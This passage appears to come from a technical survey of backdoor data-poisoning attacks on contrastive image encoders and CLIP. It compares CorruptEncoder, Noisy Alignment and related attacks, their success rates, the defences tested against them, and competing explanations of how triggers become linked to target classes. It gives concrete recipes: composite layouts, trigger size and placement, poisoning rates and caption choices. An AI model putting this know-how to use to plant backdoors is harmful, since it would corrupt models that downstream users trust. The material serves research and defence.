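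By the second theorem, the canvas should be exactly as tall as the object. Extra height would only add crop positions that miss the object or the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues found no formula for the best canvas width, so they computed p for many widths. The value of p was highest when the canvas was about twice as wide as the object.

For example, suppose a canvas 100 high and 200 wide has a 100×100 object on the left and a 20×20 trigger centred in the free area. The left edge of a crop of side 50 can be anywhere from 0 to 150, and its top edge anywhere from 0 to 50. The crop stays inside the object if its left edge is between 0 and 50, so p₁ is 50/150, or one third. It contains the trigger if its left edge is between 110 and 140 and its top edge is between 10 and 40, so p₂ = (30 × 30)/(150 × 50) = 0.12. The product p₁p₂ is 4%.

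On a canvas 300 wide, the same crops give only 1.4%, because more of them land on empty background. On a canvas 150 wide, the free strip is just 50 wide, so a crop of side 50 that avoids the object cannot move sideways at all, and the probability is zero. Averaging over all crop sizes gives:

| Canvas width | Probability p |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0.27% |
| 200 | 2.23% |
| 300 | 1.19% |

The chance in this example peaks at about 2.33%, at a width of 210 to 215, so twice the object's width is a good rule of thumb. The formula counts only pairs in which the first crop shows the object and the second shows the trigger. The reverse order works as well, and counting it doubles the chance to about 4.5% at width 200. Over 200 passes through the training data, each poisoned image would then supply about nine cleanly separated pairs.

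### How real cropping differs

Real training code usually chooses a crop's area at random, rather than its side length, and does so separately for each view. It also varies the crop's shape. Li et al. and Chen et al. used crops covering at least 20% of the image, and Liu et al. allowed crops as small as 8%.

With a 20% minimum area, the smallest square crop on the 200×100 canvas has a side of about 63, and 63% of the crops in the simplified model are smaller than that. If the code draws areas evenly between 20% and 100%, five in eight exceed half the canvas and cannot fit inside either half. The model also ignores crops that show most of the object and a little background, which probably help the attack too. Its percentages are useful for comparing layouts but do not predict how often a real training run separates the two parts.

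Zhang and colleagues tested the main prediction by training encoders on composites of different sizes. As predicted, the attack success rate was highest when the canvas was twice the object's width or height. With the object fixed at its best position, the attack also succeeded more often with the trigger at the calculated position than at a random one. In their other experiments, they placed the trigger at random within the central quarter of the free area, because a trigger in a fixed position would be easier to detect.

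### Extra images for CorruptEncoder+

CorruptEncoder brings the embeddings of triggered images close to that of the cut-out object, but this helps the attack only if the user's classifier puts that object in the target class. For example, if the target class is dogs and the attacker has three reference images, one unusual dog can spoil a third of the composites. Training on the composites can make the object less likely to be classified as a dog, because pulling the object and the trigger together may also move the object's embedding away from those of other dogs.

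CorruptEncoder+ spends some of the poisoned images on preventing this. The attacker joins a reference image to another picture of the target class, called a support image, with no trigger in the composite. Random crops then pull the reference image towards the rest of its class. In symbols, the attacker wants poisoned data that makes the following sum large:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_e) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_{cls})$$

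Here f_o, f_e and f_cls are the embeddings of the reference object, the trigger and the centre of the target class. The attacker has no access to the training loss, so they set the weight λ by choosing what share of the poisoned images are support composites. With λ = 1/4, 130 of the 650 poisoned images, or a fifth, are support composites.

On Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, support images raised the success rate from 72.1% to 79.7% with one image, 93.6% with five, and 97.9% with ten. With five support images, increasing the number of support composites from 260 to 390 lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 88.4%, presumably because fewer images were left to teach the trigger.

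### Results with three reference images

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, which they call ImageNet100-A, and poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 650 images. They then trained linear probes for four tasks: the same 100 classes, 100 other ImageNet classes (ImageNet100-B), Pets, and Oxford 102 Flowers. Each task had one target class. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

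| Attack | ImageNet100-A | ImageNet100-B | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| SSL-Backdoor | 5.5% | 14.3% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| CTRL | 28.8% | 20.5% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 89.0% |

CorruptEncoder did best on every task, even though it used three reference images and SSL-Backdoor and CTRL used 650. On small datasets, some of the 650 were duplicates. PoisonedEncoder used the same three reference images and patch as CorruptEncoder, so the difference in their results comes from how they arrange the images.

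PoisonedEncoder's success rate also varied more across four target classes in ImageNet100-B, from 7.3% for Rottweilers to 61% for Komondors, while CorruptEncoder's stayed between 84.3% and 99.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the repeated backgrounds in PoisonedEncoder's whole reference images, which is consistent with CorruptEncoder's reason for using cut-outs.

Clean accuracy barely changed:

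| Task | Clean encoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100-A | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet100-B | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| Pets | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| Flowers | 70.8% | 69.7% |

Further experiments varied one setting at a time. The attack's success rose quickly with the poisoning rate and then levelled off. It also rose with the number of reference images. A multicoloured patch worked better than a plain white or purple one, probably because nothing else in the training data resembled it. The patch had to be larger than about 20×20 pixels. The attack also worked with SimCLR, MSF and SwAV, which matches the cluster assignments of two views.

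The attack also worked when the training images were not centred on one object. When the encoder trained on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes that each contain several objects, the success rate on ImageNet100-B was 93.4% with MoCo v2 and 93.5% with MSF. When it trained on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the rates were 93.2% and 99.8%.

The attack uses only three reference objects, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may fail if these mainly show features that several classes share. They drew the references from the test set of the user's task, which makes them more representative than pictures an attacker might find elsewhere.

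### Why PoisonedEncoder scores 1% in one paper and 77% in another

Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 1.0% to 1.4% for PoisonedEncoder on ImageNet-100 in the experiments that introduced CTRL. Clean encoders scored 1.4% to 1.6%, so PoisonedEncoder had no measurable effect.

Li and colleagues explain that the attack targets specific inputs and so cannot generalise to all triggered images. That is true of its main version, which tries to move one chosen picture at a time into the target class. However well that version works, the share of other pictures that end up there would be near chance. The backdoor version, with which Liu and colleagues reached 96.5%, puts triggers on many different pictures to make the attack generalise.

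Zhang and colleagues gave PoisonedEncoder a patch trigger and measured 76.7%. The choice of version is probably the main cause of the gap, though other differences between the studies, such as Li and colleagues' smaller 64×64 images, may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues also did not test PoisonedEncoder in its original form, because they used three reference images where Liu and colleagues had used 50.

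A low score for an older attack can therefore reflect how researchers adapted it to a new test. Readers should check what the attack was designed to do, how many images it was given, and whether the new study reproduced any of its original results before drawing conclusions from the score.

### Noisy Alignment: a triggered picture beside a reference image

CorruptEncoder places its trigger on a background scene, but at test time the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that contain other objects, such as a panda. Noisy Alignment (Chen et al., ICCV 2025) trains the encoder on such pictures. Each composite combines a reference image of the target class with an ordinary picture that has the trigger pasted on it. When random crops separate the two, training pulls a panda picture with the trigger towards the target class, which encourages the encoder to ignore the panda.

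In some attacks, the attacker controls training and can pull triggered images directly towards reference images. Noisy Alignment imitates this effect with files prepared in advance. Its construction closely resembles the backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder, but it adds an analysis of the layout.

Chen and colleagues assume that both pictures are squares of the same size. The best layout then puts them side by side with no gap, on a canvas twice as wide as it is high, and places the trigger in the centre of its picture. As with CorruptEncoder, the attacker picks one of four arrangements at random for each composite.

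Their proof uses an integral like Zhang and colleagues', with an extra factor for the chance that the two crops do not overlap. The conclusion does not need that factor, because a crop inside the left picture cannot overlap one inside the right. A gap between the pictures adds only useless crop positions, so it lowers the chance that the two crops land in different pictures.

With 100×100 pictures and a 20×20 trigger, this layout has the same geometry as the 200-wide canvas in the earlier example, so the chance of separation is also 2.2%. Cropping alone therefore cannot make Noisy Alignment better than CorruptEncoder. The two methods also differ in what the two halves contain and how many reference images they use. By default, Chen and colleagues used as many reference images as poisoned images, about 650 on ImageNet-100, while CorruptEncoder needs three.

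### How much Noisy Alignment improves on earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on ImageNet-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The last row of the table shows BadEncoder, Jia and colleagues' weight-editing attack, to indicate what an attacker with full control over training can achieve.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
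| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| BLTO, adjusted | 34.0% | 47.1% | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| BadEncoder | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Noisy Alignment had the highest success rate of the data-poisoning attacks with three of the four training methods, but BLTO did better with BYOL. Chen and colleagues still report gains of 1.2 to 45.9 percentage points over earlier attacks, because they use the adjusted figures for BLTO.

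Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's learned trigger sent 80% to 90% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class even with an unpoisoned encoder. They apparently subtracted this baseline, which reduced BLTO's success rate on CIFAR-10 from about 99% to between 9% and 18%. On ImageNet-100, the baselines implied by the table are lower, from 8.5% to 30.5%, so poisoning accounts for most of the effect.

An attacker may not care why a trigger works, but a trigger's success is not evidence of a backdoor if it also fools clean encoders. Some of BLTO's high success on CIFAR-10 in other studies may therefore not have come from poisoning.

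On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's success rate was 72.6% to 85.6%, compared with 40.1% to 69.2% for SSL-Backdoor. Chen and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.5%, but they used about 2,500 poisoned images, which is 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

### Why CorruptEncoder did so much worse in the second comparison

In the same table, the improved version, CorruptEncoder+, had a success rate of 20% to 55%, yet Zhang and colleagues measured 96.2% for the plain version with MoCo v2. A poor choice of reference images probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues used the ones that Zhang and colleagues had released.

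Training length may explain part of the difference in success rates. Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data, and Zhang and colleagues for 200 with MoCo v2. When Chen and colleagues tracked three runs of CorruptEncoder, the success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes and then often declined. They suspect that later training, which spreads embeddings more evenly, weakens the link between the trigger and the reference object. But even the early peak was well below 96.2%, so training length does not explain the whole difference.

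The patch attack shows the opposite pattern. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, it averaged under 10% in the two studies that trained for 200 passes (Saha and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues). Chen and colleagues measured 50.9% after 300 passes, close to what Wang and colleagues found, also after 300. The studies differed in other ways, so longer training is only one possible cause. A direct test would train one encoder on each kind of poison and measure both attacks throughout training.

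Noisy Alignment's lead over CorruptEncoder is therefore less certain than it appears in the table. The lead comes from one research group's setup, in which CorruptEncoder performed far below its published level and had far fewer reference images.

### What Noisy Alignment needs to work

With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues found that the attack's success rate passed 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.2% and reached 84.8% at 0.5% and 94.8% at 1%. The trigger also had to be fairly large. A 10×10 patch had almost no effect (0.2%), a 30×30 patch gave 53.4%, and a 100×100 patch gave 98.7%.

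Larger networks were no more resistant to the attack. Its success rate was 84.8% on ResNet-18, 86.9% on ResNet-50, and 90.5% on Swin-small, a kind of vision transformer.

Using a single arrangement for all composites raised the success rate to about 98%, from 84.8% with random arrangements. Chen and colleagues still preferred random arrangements, expecting them to generalise better. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, mixing all four arrangements had succeeded in eight of ten trials, compared with four to six for any single arrangement. The layout theory treats the four as equivalent, so it explains neither result.

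An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target class. With SimSiam and four target classes, the average success rate was still above 92%. For each target class, the number of poisoned images was half the number of images in the class, so the total grew with the number of targets.

The attack weakened when the user's task and the attacker's reference images came from a different dataset than the encoder's training images. Chen and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2 and SimSiam and measured these success rates:

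| Source of reference images | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 77.1% | 84.3% |
| STL-10 | 59.0% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 49.8% |

The last two datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. The backdoor still works in these cases, but an attacker who cannot predict the user's task should expect a weaker attack than the main results suggest.

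### How Noisy Alignment fares against defences

Some defences do stop the attack, but they also reduce accuracy on clean images. One is distillation, in which the defender trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one using only clean images. Chen and colleagues found that this cut the attack's success rate to below 1%, but clean accuracy fell considerably. Restricting random cropping had a similar effect on both.

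Detection worked on CIFAR-10 but mostly failed on ImageNet-100. Chen and colleagues scored detectors by AUC, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. DECREE, which looks for a hidden trigger in an encoder, scored 0.96 against Noisy Alignment on CIFAR-10, and Beatrix, which looks for unusual patterns in the encoder's features, scored 0.99. On ImageNet-100, DECREE scored 0.31, worse than guessing, and DeDe, which tries to reconstruct images from their embeddings, scored 0.58.

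These figures don't show that Noisy Alignment is especially stealthy. On ImageNet-100, DECREE scored only 0.52 against both BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor, so it failed on every attack in the comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger images are harder for detectors in general.

A defender can also search the training data with PatchSearch, which looks for images containing a small patch that changes how the encoder groups other images. Against Noisy Alignment with MoCo v2, PatchSearch removed 38,710 images, about 30% of the training set, but caught only 46.3% of the poisoned ones, and the attack success rate was still 61.0%. With SimSiam, it removed 28,666 images, and the success rate was still 77.1%.

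## Why the encoder links the trigger to the target class

Researchers have proposed three explanations for how a poisoned encoder learns, without labels, to link a trigger to a class. Saha and colleagues think the encoder learns the trigger as part of the class's usual surroundings. Zhang and colleagues attribute the link to pairs of crops in which one shows the object and the other the trigger. Li and colleagues argue that the trigger and the object blend within a single embedding, so aligning two views of the image also aligns the trigger with the object. Each group was explaining its own attack, and the evidence suggests that the attacks do not all work the same way.

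### The trigger as context

The patch in Saha and colleagues' attack has a rigid shape and looks almost the same in every view, while a dog looks different from one crop to the next. The encoder can therefore easily match two views of a patched picture by detecting the patch. Because the patch appears only on the target class during training, the encoder learns to treat it as context for that class, much as it might treat snow as context for skis. At test time the patch looks the same, and the encoder's strong response to it outweighs the rest of the picture.

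Several results support parts of this account. The attack was weak when Saha and colleagues spread the patch over images from random classes, and also with Jigsaw, RotNet and masked autoencoders, which do not match views. In their two-dimensional map of a poisoned encoder's embeddings, 50 patched pictures from various classes lay close to the clean pictures of the target class, whereas with a clean encoder they were scattered.

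The last step of the argument has the least support. With MoCo v2, the patch failed to outweigh the rest of the picture more than 90% of the time.

### When only one view carries the trigger

The patch attack might also work because random cropping sometimes leaves the patch in one view and removes it from the other. Training would then match a patched view of a dog with an unpatched view of the same dog, which could teach the encoder to associate the patch with dogs.

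Saha and colleagues tested this idea with MoCo v2, which processes the two views in separate branches. For each poisoned picture, one randomly chosen branch received a view of the patched version, and the other received a view of the clean original. The table shows the average number of patched test images that the classifier wrongly put in the target class.

| Training data | False positives | Accuracy on clean images |
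|---|---|---|
| No poisoned images | 23 | 49.9% |
| Ordinary attack | 461 | 50.1% |
| Patch in one branch only | 52 | 50.6% |
| Patch in one branch only, plus patched images from random classes in both branches | 47 | 50.4% |

Confining the patch to one view cut the attack's success rate from about 9% to 1%, compared with 0.5% for a clean encoder. Saha and colleagues conclude that their attack probably does not depend on pairs in which only one view shows the patch.

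The last row of the table shows that the attack still failed when extra patched images gave the encoder in this control enough chance to learn what the patch looks like. However, those images also put the patch on other classes, which weakens the exclusive pairing that the context explanation requires, so the control without them is the clearer test.

CTRL's wave pattern also has to survive in both views, which blur can prevent. When Chen and colleagues tested CTRL on CIFAR-10 with four training methods, its success rate was 11% to 22% when training included blur and 40% to 81% when it didn't.

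### One crop for the object, another for the trigger

If Zhang and colleagues are right, CorruptEncoder should fail when training never pairs a crop of the object with a crop of the trigger. They changed how the training program alters its images and measured the effect on the attack, with ImageNet100-B as the user's task:

| Training recipe | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoCo v2 | 61.2% | 89.9% |
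| No random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Random cropping, but no other alterations | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Localized cropping | 56.3% | 0.9% |

Without random cropping, the trigger had no measurable effect compared with a clean encoder trained the same way, which scored 2.2%. But clean accuracy also fell by half. An encoder that has barely learned to tell dogs from other things may be unable to link a trigger to dogs, regardless of why the attack normally works.

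The third row of the table makes this alternative less likely. Removing the other alterations, such as colour changes and blur, also damaged the encoder, yet the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Noisy Alignment, requiring every crop to cover at least 80% of the picture reduced the success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%, close to the 44.7% in Zhang and colleagues' test. A crop that large cannot fit inside either half of a composite. With no random cropping at all, the success rate was 0.9% and accuracy was 36.1%.

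Localized cropping is a more precise test because it keeps random crops but takes both from nearly the same place. It crops the first view, enlarges that region by a fraction δ, and takes the second crop from inside it, so usually both views show the object or both show the trigger. With δ = 0.2, the attack's success rate fell to 0.9%, the same as for a clean encoder, while accuracy fell by only about five percentage points.

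The attack recovered as Zhang and colleagues allowed the crops to lie further apart:

| δ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 84.1% |

This is strong evidence that composites work by separating the object from the trigger. Accuracy rose along with the attack's success, so the distant crops that help the attacker also seem to help the encoder learn.

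The attack's success rate was still 90.8% with ContrastiveCrop, a method that finds the important part of each picture and crops within it. Zhang and colleagues explain that this part contained both the object and the trigger, so the crops could still separate them.

### Why both results can be true

The two sets of tests seem to conflict. Matching a view that has the trigger with one that lacks it produced almost no backdoor in Saha and colleagues' control, but such pairs appear to cause the backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' attack.

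The findings are probably compatible because the pairs differ in what they show besides the patch, though neither group tested this explanation. In the one-view control, both views come from a picture of a dog, so the encoder can match them by the dog. The patch appears in only one view, so training favours an encoder that ignores it, as with a change of colour.

In a composite, the view with the trigger contains no dog. The two views share little except perhaps some background, so the encoder can match them well only by giving the trigger and the dog similar embeddings.

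Chen and colleagues make a related argument about Noisy Alignment. If both crops contain parts of the trigger and of the reference image, they warn, the encoder may use the shared content to match the crops without learning what the attacker intended. Ideally, they say, one crop contains the trigger and nothing from the reference image, and the other lies entirely within the reference image.

If this is right, a trigger placed on the object must appear in both views, while a trigger placed beside the object works best when it appears in only one. Localized cropping might then do little against the original patch attack, because two crops from nearly the same part of the image would often both contain the patch. Running that attack with localized cropping would test this.

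### Blending trigger and object in one embedding

Li and colleagues' explanation of CTRL concerns triggers that lie on top of the object. Let x be a clean picture from the target class, r the trigger and x_* the picture with the trigger added. They assume that the encoder f blends the two in proportion:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1 and says how much of the embedding comes from the trigger. Training increases the similarity between two views of the picture, x_* and x_*⁺. Let a and a⁺ be the embeddings of the clean object in the two views, and b and b⁺ those of the trigger. Multiplied out, the similarity is

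$$(1-\alpha)^2\,(a \cdot a^+) \;+\; \alpha^2\,(b \cdot b^+) \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\big[\,a \cdot b^+ + b \cdot a^+\,\big]$$

The first term compares the object with itself across the two views, and the second compares the trigger with itself. The terms in square brackets compare the object with the trigger. Increasing the total can therefore pull the trigger's embedding towards the object's, even without a label linking them. With α = 0.3, the weights are 0.49 for the object, 0.09 for the trigger and 0.21 for each of the two cross terms.

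From this, Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected similarity between a clean target-class picture and a picture from another class that carries the trigger:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \;\ge\; \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here x̃_* is the triggered picture from the other class, and ε is the maximum amount by which the similarity between two views of the same picture can fall below 1. The proof also assumes that clean pictures from different classes have embeddings at right angles, so only the trigger can make the two pictures similar. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.04 at α = 0.1, peaks at 0.55 near α = 0.78, and drops below zero at α = 0.95.

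Li and colleagues take this to mean that a trigger can be too weak or too strong. The bound alone does not establish that a trigger can be too strong, because the actual similarity may stay high even when its lower bound falls.

### Whether embeddings really blend this way

The mixing assumption is doubtful because encoders are highly nonlinear. Li and colleagues say it holds only approximately, for encoders that mix linearly. They cite mixup, which trains networks on blended images to encourage linear mixing, but they do not use it in their own training.

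The derivation also never rescales the blended embedding to length 1, although cosine similarity compares only directions. If the truck and trigger embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, and α = 0.5, the blend has a length of about 0.71, and the dot product of two identical blends is 0.5. The proof assumes that training brings this product close to 1, which is possible only if the truck and trigger embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

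After rescaling, however, two identical blends have a similarity of exactly 1 even though the truck and the trigger are still at right angles, so the encoder could match the views perfectly without linking the trigger to the truck. The expansion shows one way the link could form but does not prove that training must create it.

Li and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation better than the proof does. They added the trigger to 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images from all classes and found each triggered image's 100 nearest neighbours among clean images. As they increased the trigger's strength in both training and testing, the share of neighbours from the target class rose from zero to 100%, then fell gradually back to zero. The attack success rate followed a similar curve, with a slight lag. In a supervised classifier, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

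This decline is consistent with the earlier finding that a stronger trigger at test time raised CTRL's success rate to 99%. The training images in that experiment still carried a faint trigger, so the encoder could also learn from the object.

### How these backdoors differ from supervised ones

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), including several of CTRL's designers, extended the comparison in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They poisoned 1% of the training data for supervised classifiers and for SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo encoders, and adjusted the length of training so that clean accuracy would be similar for both kinds of learning.

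In the supervised classifiers, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images. For patch and frequency triggers, the poisoned loss dropped to almost zero within the first few passes through the data. In the contrastive encoders, the two losses fell at a similar pace, which is surprising if, as in the context explanation, detecting the trigger is an easy way to match views.

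A rough calculation with the SimCLR loss suggests why the trigger alone is not enough. Take a batch of 512 images, five of them poisoned, and an encoder that responds only to the trigger. The encoder gives all ten poisoned views the same embedding, so it cannot match two views of the same poisoned image without confusing them with the eight views of the other poisoned images. With a temperature of 0.1, the loss on a poisoned view is about 2.2. This is well below the 6.9 that would result if every view had the same embedding, but the encoder can reduce it further only by also using the content of the images. The argument does not cover BYOL, which has no negative pairs, although BYOL's losses behaved similarly.

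The difference matters for a defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates training images whose loss drops unusually fast. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a frequency trigger:

| Share of training images isolated | Poisoned images caught, supervised | Poisoned images caught, contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

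They attribute the rise in the last column mainly to the low poisoning rate. But isolating a random 5% of the images would catch only 5% of the poisoned ones, and the defence caught nearly eight times as many. The loss therefore still carries some information about which images are poisoned, though too little for a precise filter.

The embeddings also differed. Li and colleagues took clean images from the target class and counted how many of their nearest neighbours were poisoned. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, and roughly the same share were clean images from the target class. In the supervised classifiers, poisoned images were about as common among the neighbours as images from any unrelated class.

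They also cut a SimCLR encoder short at several points and trained a classifier on the output of each shortened version:

| Where the encoder ends | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, block 2 (full encoder) | 83.1% | 86.4% |

The backdoor became effective in the same late layers that improved ordinary classification, so a defender cannot find a late layer that serves only the backdoor and remove it.

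Li and colleagues estimated how much of a picture's original content survives in its embedding after the trigger is added. In supervised classifiers, a strong trigger quickly reduced the surviving content to a minimum while the attack kept working. Contrastive attacks worked best when some of the content remained. They interpret this to mean that the content links the poisoned images to the target class, while the trigger links the images to one another.

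Dai and colleagues found that images with the trigger sit close together in embedding space whatever they originally showed, even when the attack has a low success rate. An encoder may therefore recognise a trigger well without placing those images near the target class.

### Removing the rest of the picture

A test picture's own content can still compete with the trigger. Chen and colleagues analyse this by splitting the embedding of a triggered picture into two parts. Let u be the embedding of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and v the embedding of the triggered picture. Then

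$$v = a\,u + v_\perp, \qquad a = v^\top u, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

The number a measures how far v extends in the direction of the reference image. The remainder, v_⊥, is perpendicular to that direction and contains everything else the encoder has captured, such as the panda in a panda picture with the trigger added. An attacker can increase the similarity by raising a or by shrinking v_⊥.

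Suppose that the target class is "truck", and that the embedding of a triggered image has a component a = 0.6 in the truck direction and a remainder of length 0.8 that points towards pandas. Its cosine similarity to the truck direction is 0.6, and a classifier that compares the two directions chooses "panda". If the remainder shrinks to 0.3 while the trigger's contribution a stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.89 and the classifier chooses "truck", because the panda component is now smaller than the truck component.

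Chen and colleagues present these as two separate objectives. For an embedding of fixed length they are the same objective, because a² and the squared length of v_⊥ sum to a constant, so one grows only if the other shrinks. The split is more useful for showing that Noisy Alignment's composites directly train the encoder to shrink v_⊥, while triggers placed only on target-class pictures do not.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this could achieve by giving the attacker control over training and pairing triggered ordinary pictures directly with reference images. On ImageNet-100, success rates were 96.1% to 98.5% across four training methods, compared with 33.9% to 70.2% for the patch attack. The embeddings of triggered images also varied less in directions perpendicular to the reference. Because these runs also strengthened the pull towards the reference, they do not show how much of the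 gain came from discarding the original content.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports that attention, the weighting that determines which parts of a picture influence the embedding, fell mostly on the trigger in backdoored encoders and very little on the ordinary content. As the researchers masked more of a triggered picture, the trigger eventually stopped working. Attention then returned abruptly to the ordinary content, and the embedding changed sharply. The encoder could still represent that content, but the trigger had been suppressing its influence.

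## Poisoning image-text pairs, and how little poison is enough

An attacker who poisons unlabelled pictures has to rely on training to connect the trigger with the target class. Encoders such as CLIP train on pictures with captions, so the attacker can name the target class in the caption. For example, the attacker can paste the trigger onto any picture and caption it "a photo of a basketball".

### What a caption does for the attacker

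CLIP's loss has the same form as SimCLR's, except that a positive pair is a picture and its caption. Each time the poisoned pair appears, training pulls the embedding of the triggered picture towards the text embedding of "a photo of a basketball". The attack does not depend on a favourable random crop. It also works well against zero-shot classification, which compares pictures with sentences of this kind.

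Training updates both encoders at once, so it can bring a poisoned pair together by moving the image's embedding, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the first study of such attacks on image-text encoders, address this by using many different captions, since moving the image's embedding is then easier than moving those of all the captions. They find the captions by searching the training data for the name of the target class, or take them from the 80 standard sentences that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification.

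### One chosen picture, or any picture with a trigger

Carlini and Terzis tested two attacks that differ only in the pictures. If C is the set of captions, the poisoned pairs are

$$P_{\text{one}} = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}, \qquad P_{\text{trigger}} = \{(x_i \oplus e,\; c) : c \in C,\ x_i \in X\}$$

Here x′ is a single picture that the attacker wants misclassified, X is a set of ordinary pictures, and x_i ⊕ e is a picture from X with the trigger e pasted on.

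The attack on one picture is not a backdoor, because it uses no trigger. The encoder only has to memorise that picture. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models. They chose each picture at random from the validation set of Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, and each target class at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With three poisoned pairs among the three million in Conceptual Captions, zero-shot classification put the chosen picture in the attacker's class in 40% of attempts. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million from another collection, YFCC, it did so in 20%.

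The trigger attack is harder than the attack on a single picture, which used three poisoned pairs, because the encoder must learn to respond to the patch on pictures it has never seen. The patch was a 16×16 checkerboard in the upper left corner, covering less than 1% of the picture. Poisoning 300 pairs in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01% of the dataset, gave a zero-shot attack success rate of 50%.

Later papers often report these results imprecisely. Chen and colleagues write that corrupting one millionth of the data can make a model misclassify a backdoored test input, but that rate is for the attack without a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the rate as under 0.1% and describes the affected models as downstream classifiers. But the 50% result is for zero-shot classification, and Carlini and Terzis warn that the backdoor may not affect a linear probe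 on the same encoder.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated the trigger attack in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, using the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still online. With "banana" as the target class and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, they measured 100% success on a ResNet-50 encoder. Their captions followed the standard zero-shot sentences, while Carlini and Terzis used captions found in the dataset for this attack. This probably explains much of the difference in results.

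The result depends on the encoder and on the captions. For a vision transformer, Huang and colleagues used ten times as much poison and measured 99.8% attack success. When they left the captions unchanged and put the patch only on pictures whose captions mentioned bananas, a poisoning rate of 0.07% gave 95% success on ResNet-50 but 19% on the transformer. All these encoders were weak, with about 15% to 17% zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures.

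### When the encoder hardly knows the target class

A caption links the trigger to a word, which helps the attacker only if the encoder also links that word to pictures of the target class. Zhang and colleagues adapted CorruptEncoder to address this problem. Half of their poisoned pairs are of the usual kind, with the trigger on a background picture and a caption naming the target class. The other half combine the same kind of caption with a picture of a reference object from the target class, without the trigger. The encoder then links the trigger to the object through the class name in both sets of captions.

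They poisoned 500 of 500,000 Conceptual Captions pairs, a rate of 0.1%, and trained a linear probe on 100 ImageNet classes. These are the attack success rates:

| Target class | Clean encoder | Carlini and Terzis's attack | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 1.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 1.4% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 1.7% | 0% | 57.0% |
| Komondor | 0.3% | 0% | 60.9% |
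| Lorikeet | 1.9% | 0.1% | 89.0% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the training data contained few pairs about the last three classes. The older attack may have moved triggered pictures close to the word "Rottweiler", but the linear probe learns from photographs of Rottweilers, which the encoder had placed elsewhere. This could also explain why the attack failed on some of Carlini and Terzis's linear probes. CorruptEncoder's advantage may shrink on a dataset of hundreds of millions of pairs, which would include many more Rottweilers.

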